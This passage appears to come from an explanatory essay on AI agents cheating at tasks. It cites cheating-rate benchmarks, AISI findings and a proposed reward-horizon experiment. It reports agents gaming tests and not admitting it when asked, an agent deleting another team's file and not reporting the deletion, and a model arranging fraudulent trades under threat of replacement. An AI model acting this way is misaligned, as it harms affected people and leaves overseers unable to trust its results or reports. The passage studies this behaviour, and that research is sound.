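Given the same target, GPT-6 Astra proposed inflated trades and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

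| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest on the same scenarios, so the metric alone doesn't determine whether an agent games it. The rates also vary widely within one company. The tracker can't show whether training, general ability or something else accounts for these differences. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the details of a model's training substantially shape how it cheats, not only how capable it is.

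Cheating is not itself short-termism. An agent that searches the internet for a test's answers gives up no later benefit, and breaking into the system that runs the test can take a long series of careful steps. Some of Gray Swan's cases involve damage that appears later. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It freed the space by deleting a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion, leaving someone else to discover the loss.

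A low rate in one test doesn't guarantee good behavior in another. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests, but the earlier GPT-6 Astra arranged fraudulent trades in Sugiura and colleagues' simulation. The newer version may be more honest, or the threat of replacement may cause behavior that ordinary tasks don't.

Instructions reduce cheating, but less reliably than the coffee experiment suggests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but it increased in four models.

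With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' results as much as fivefold. If graders reduced every score by the average amount, they would penalize models that didn't cheat and still overrate those that cheated most. Stein's model predicts that such a fixed correction would also fail to stop the inflation. Kouremetis didn't train models under a fixed correction, so that prediction remains untested.

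Asking agents what they did is a poor substitute for checking. Graham and colleagues learned a great deal from asking finance chiefs, who knew what they had cut and why. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. A survey asking agents about neglected upkeep could get similarly unreliable answers.

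### An experiment that would isolate the reward horizon

None of these studies changes only the reward horizon of an agent built on a leading language model and then measures delayed harm. Researchers could do this in a simulated factory that includes the repair from the first section, which costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 2 units ten steps later. They would train copies of the same model on 20-step runs with identical instructions and change only the reward calculation.

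| Version | What the reward counts | Choice with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything through step 20, without discounting | Repair |
| Cut-off | Everything through step 8 | Skip the repair |
| Discounted | Everything through step 20, with a factor of 0.90 | Skip the repair |
| Incomplete | Everything through step 20 except breakdown losses | Skip the repair |

The factory would run for all 20 steps in every version, so all the agents would face the same machines and breakdowns. If only the copies trained on the full reward made the repair, the narrow reward would be the likely reason the others skipped it. If every copy made it, habits learned from human writing may have survived training on the narrow reward. The researchers could then move the agents to a new factory without any reward. If some copies still skipped repairs there, they would have learned a habit that persists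 after the reward is removed.

Two more versions would test whether profits cluster at a pass mark. One would give the same reward for any profit above the mark, and the other would give a reward proportional to profit. Extra profit would have to take effort, or the agents might overshoot the mark, as they did in the coffee simulation.

The experiment would need far more than the three runs per setting that are common in business simulations. Researchers would need about 390 runs of each version to distinguish reliably between agents that skip half of their repairs and agents that skip 40 percent. A 90-day run in Sugiura and colleagues' simulation costs $124 on average, so each version would cost about $48,000 before any training, although a simple factory should be much cheaper. Researchers would also have to train several copies of the agent for each version, because from hundreds of runs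 with one copy they could learn only about that copy.
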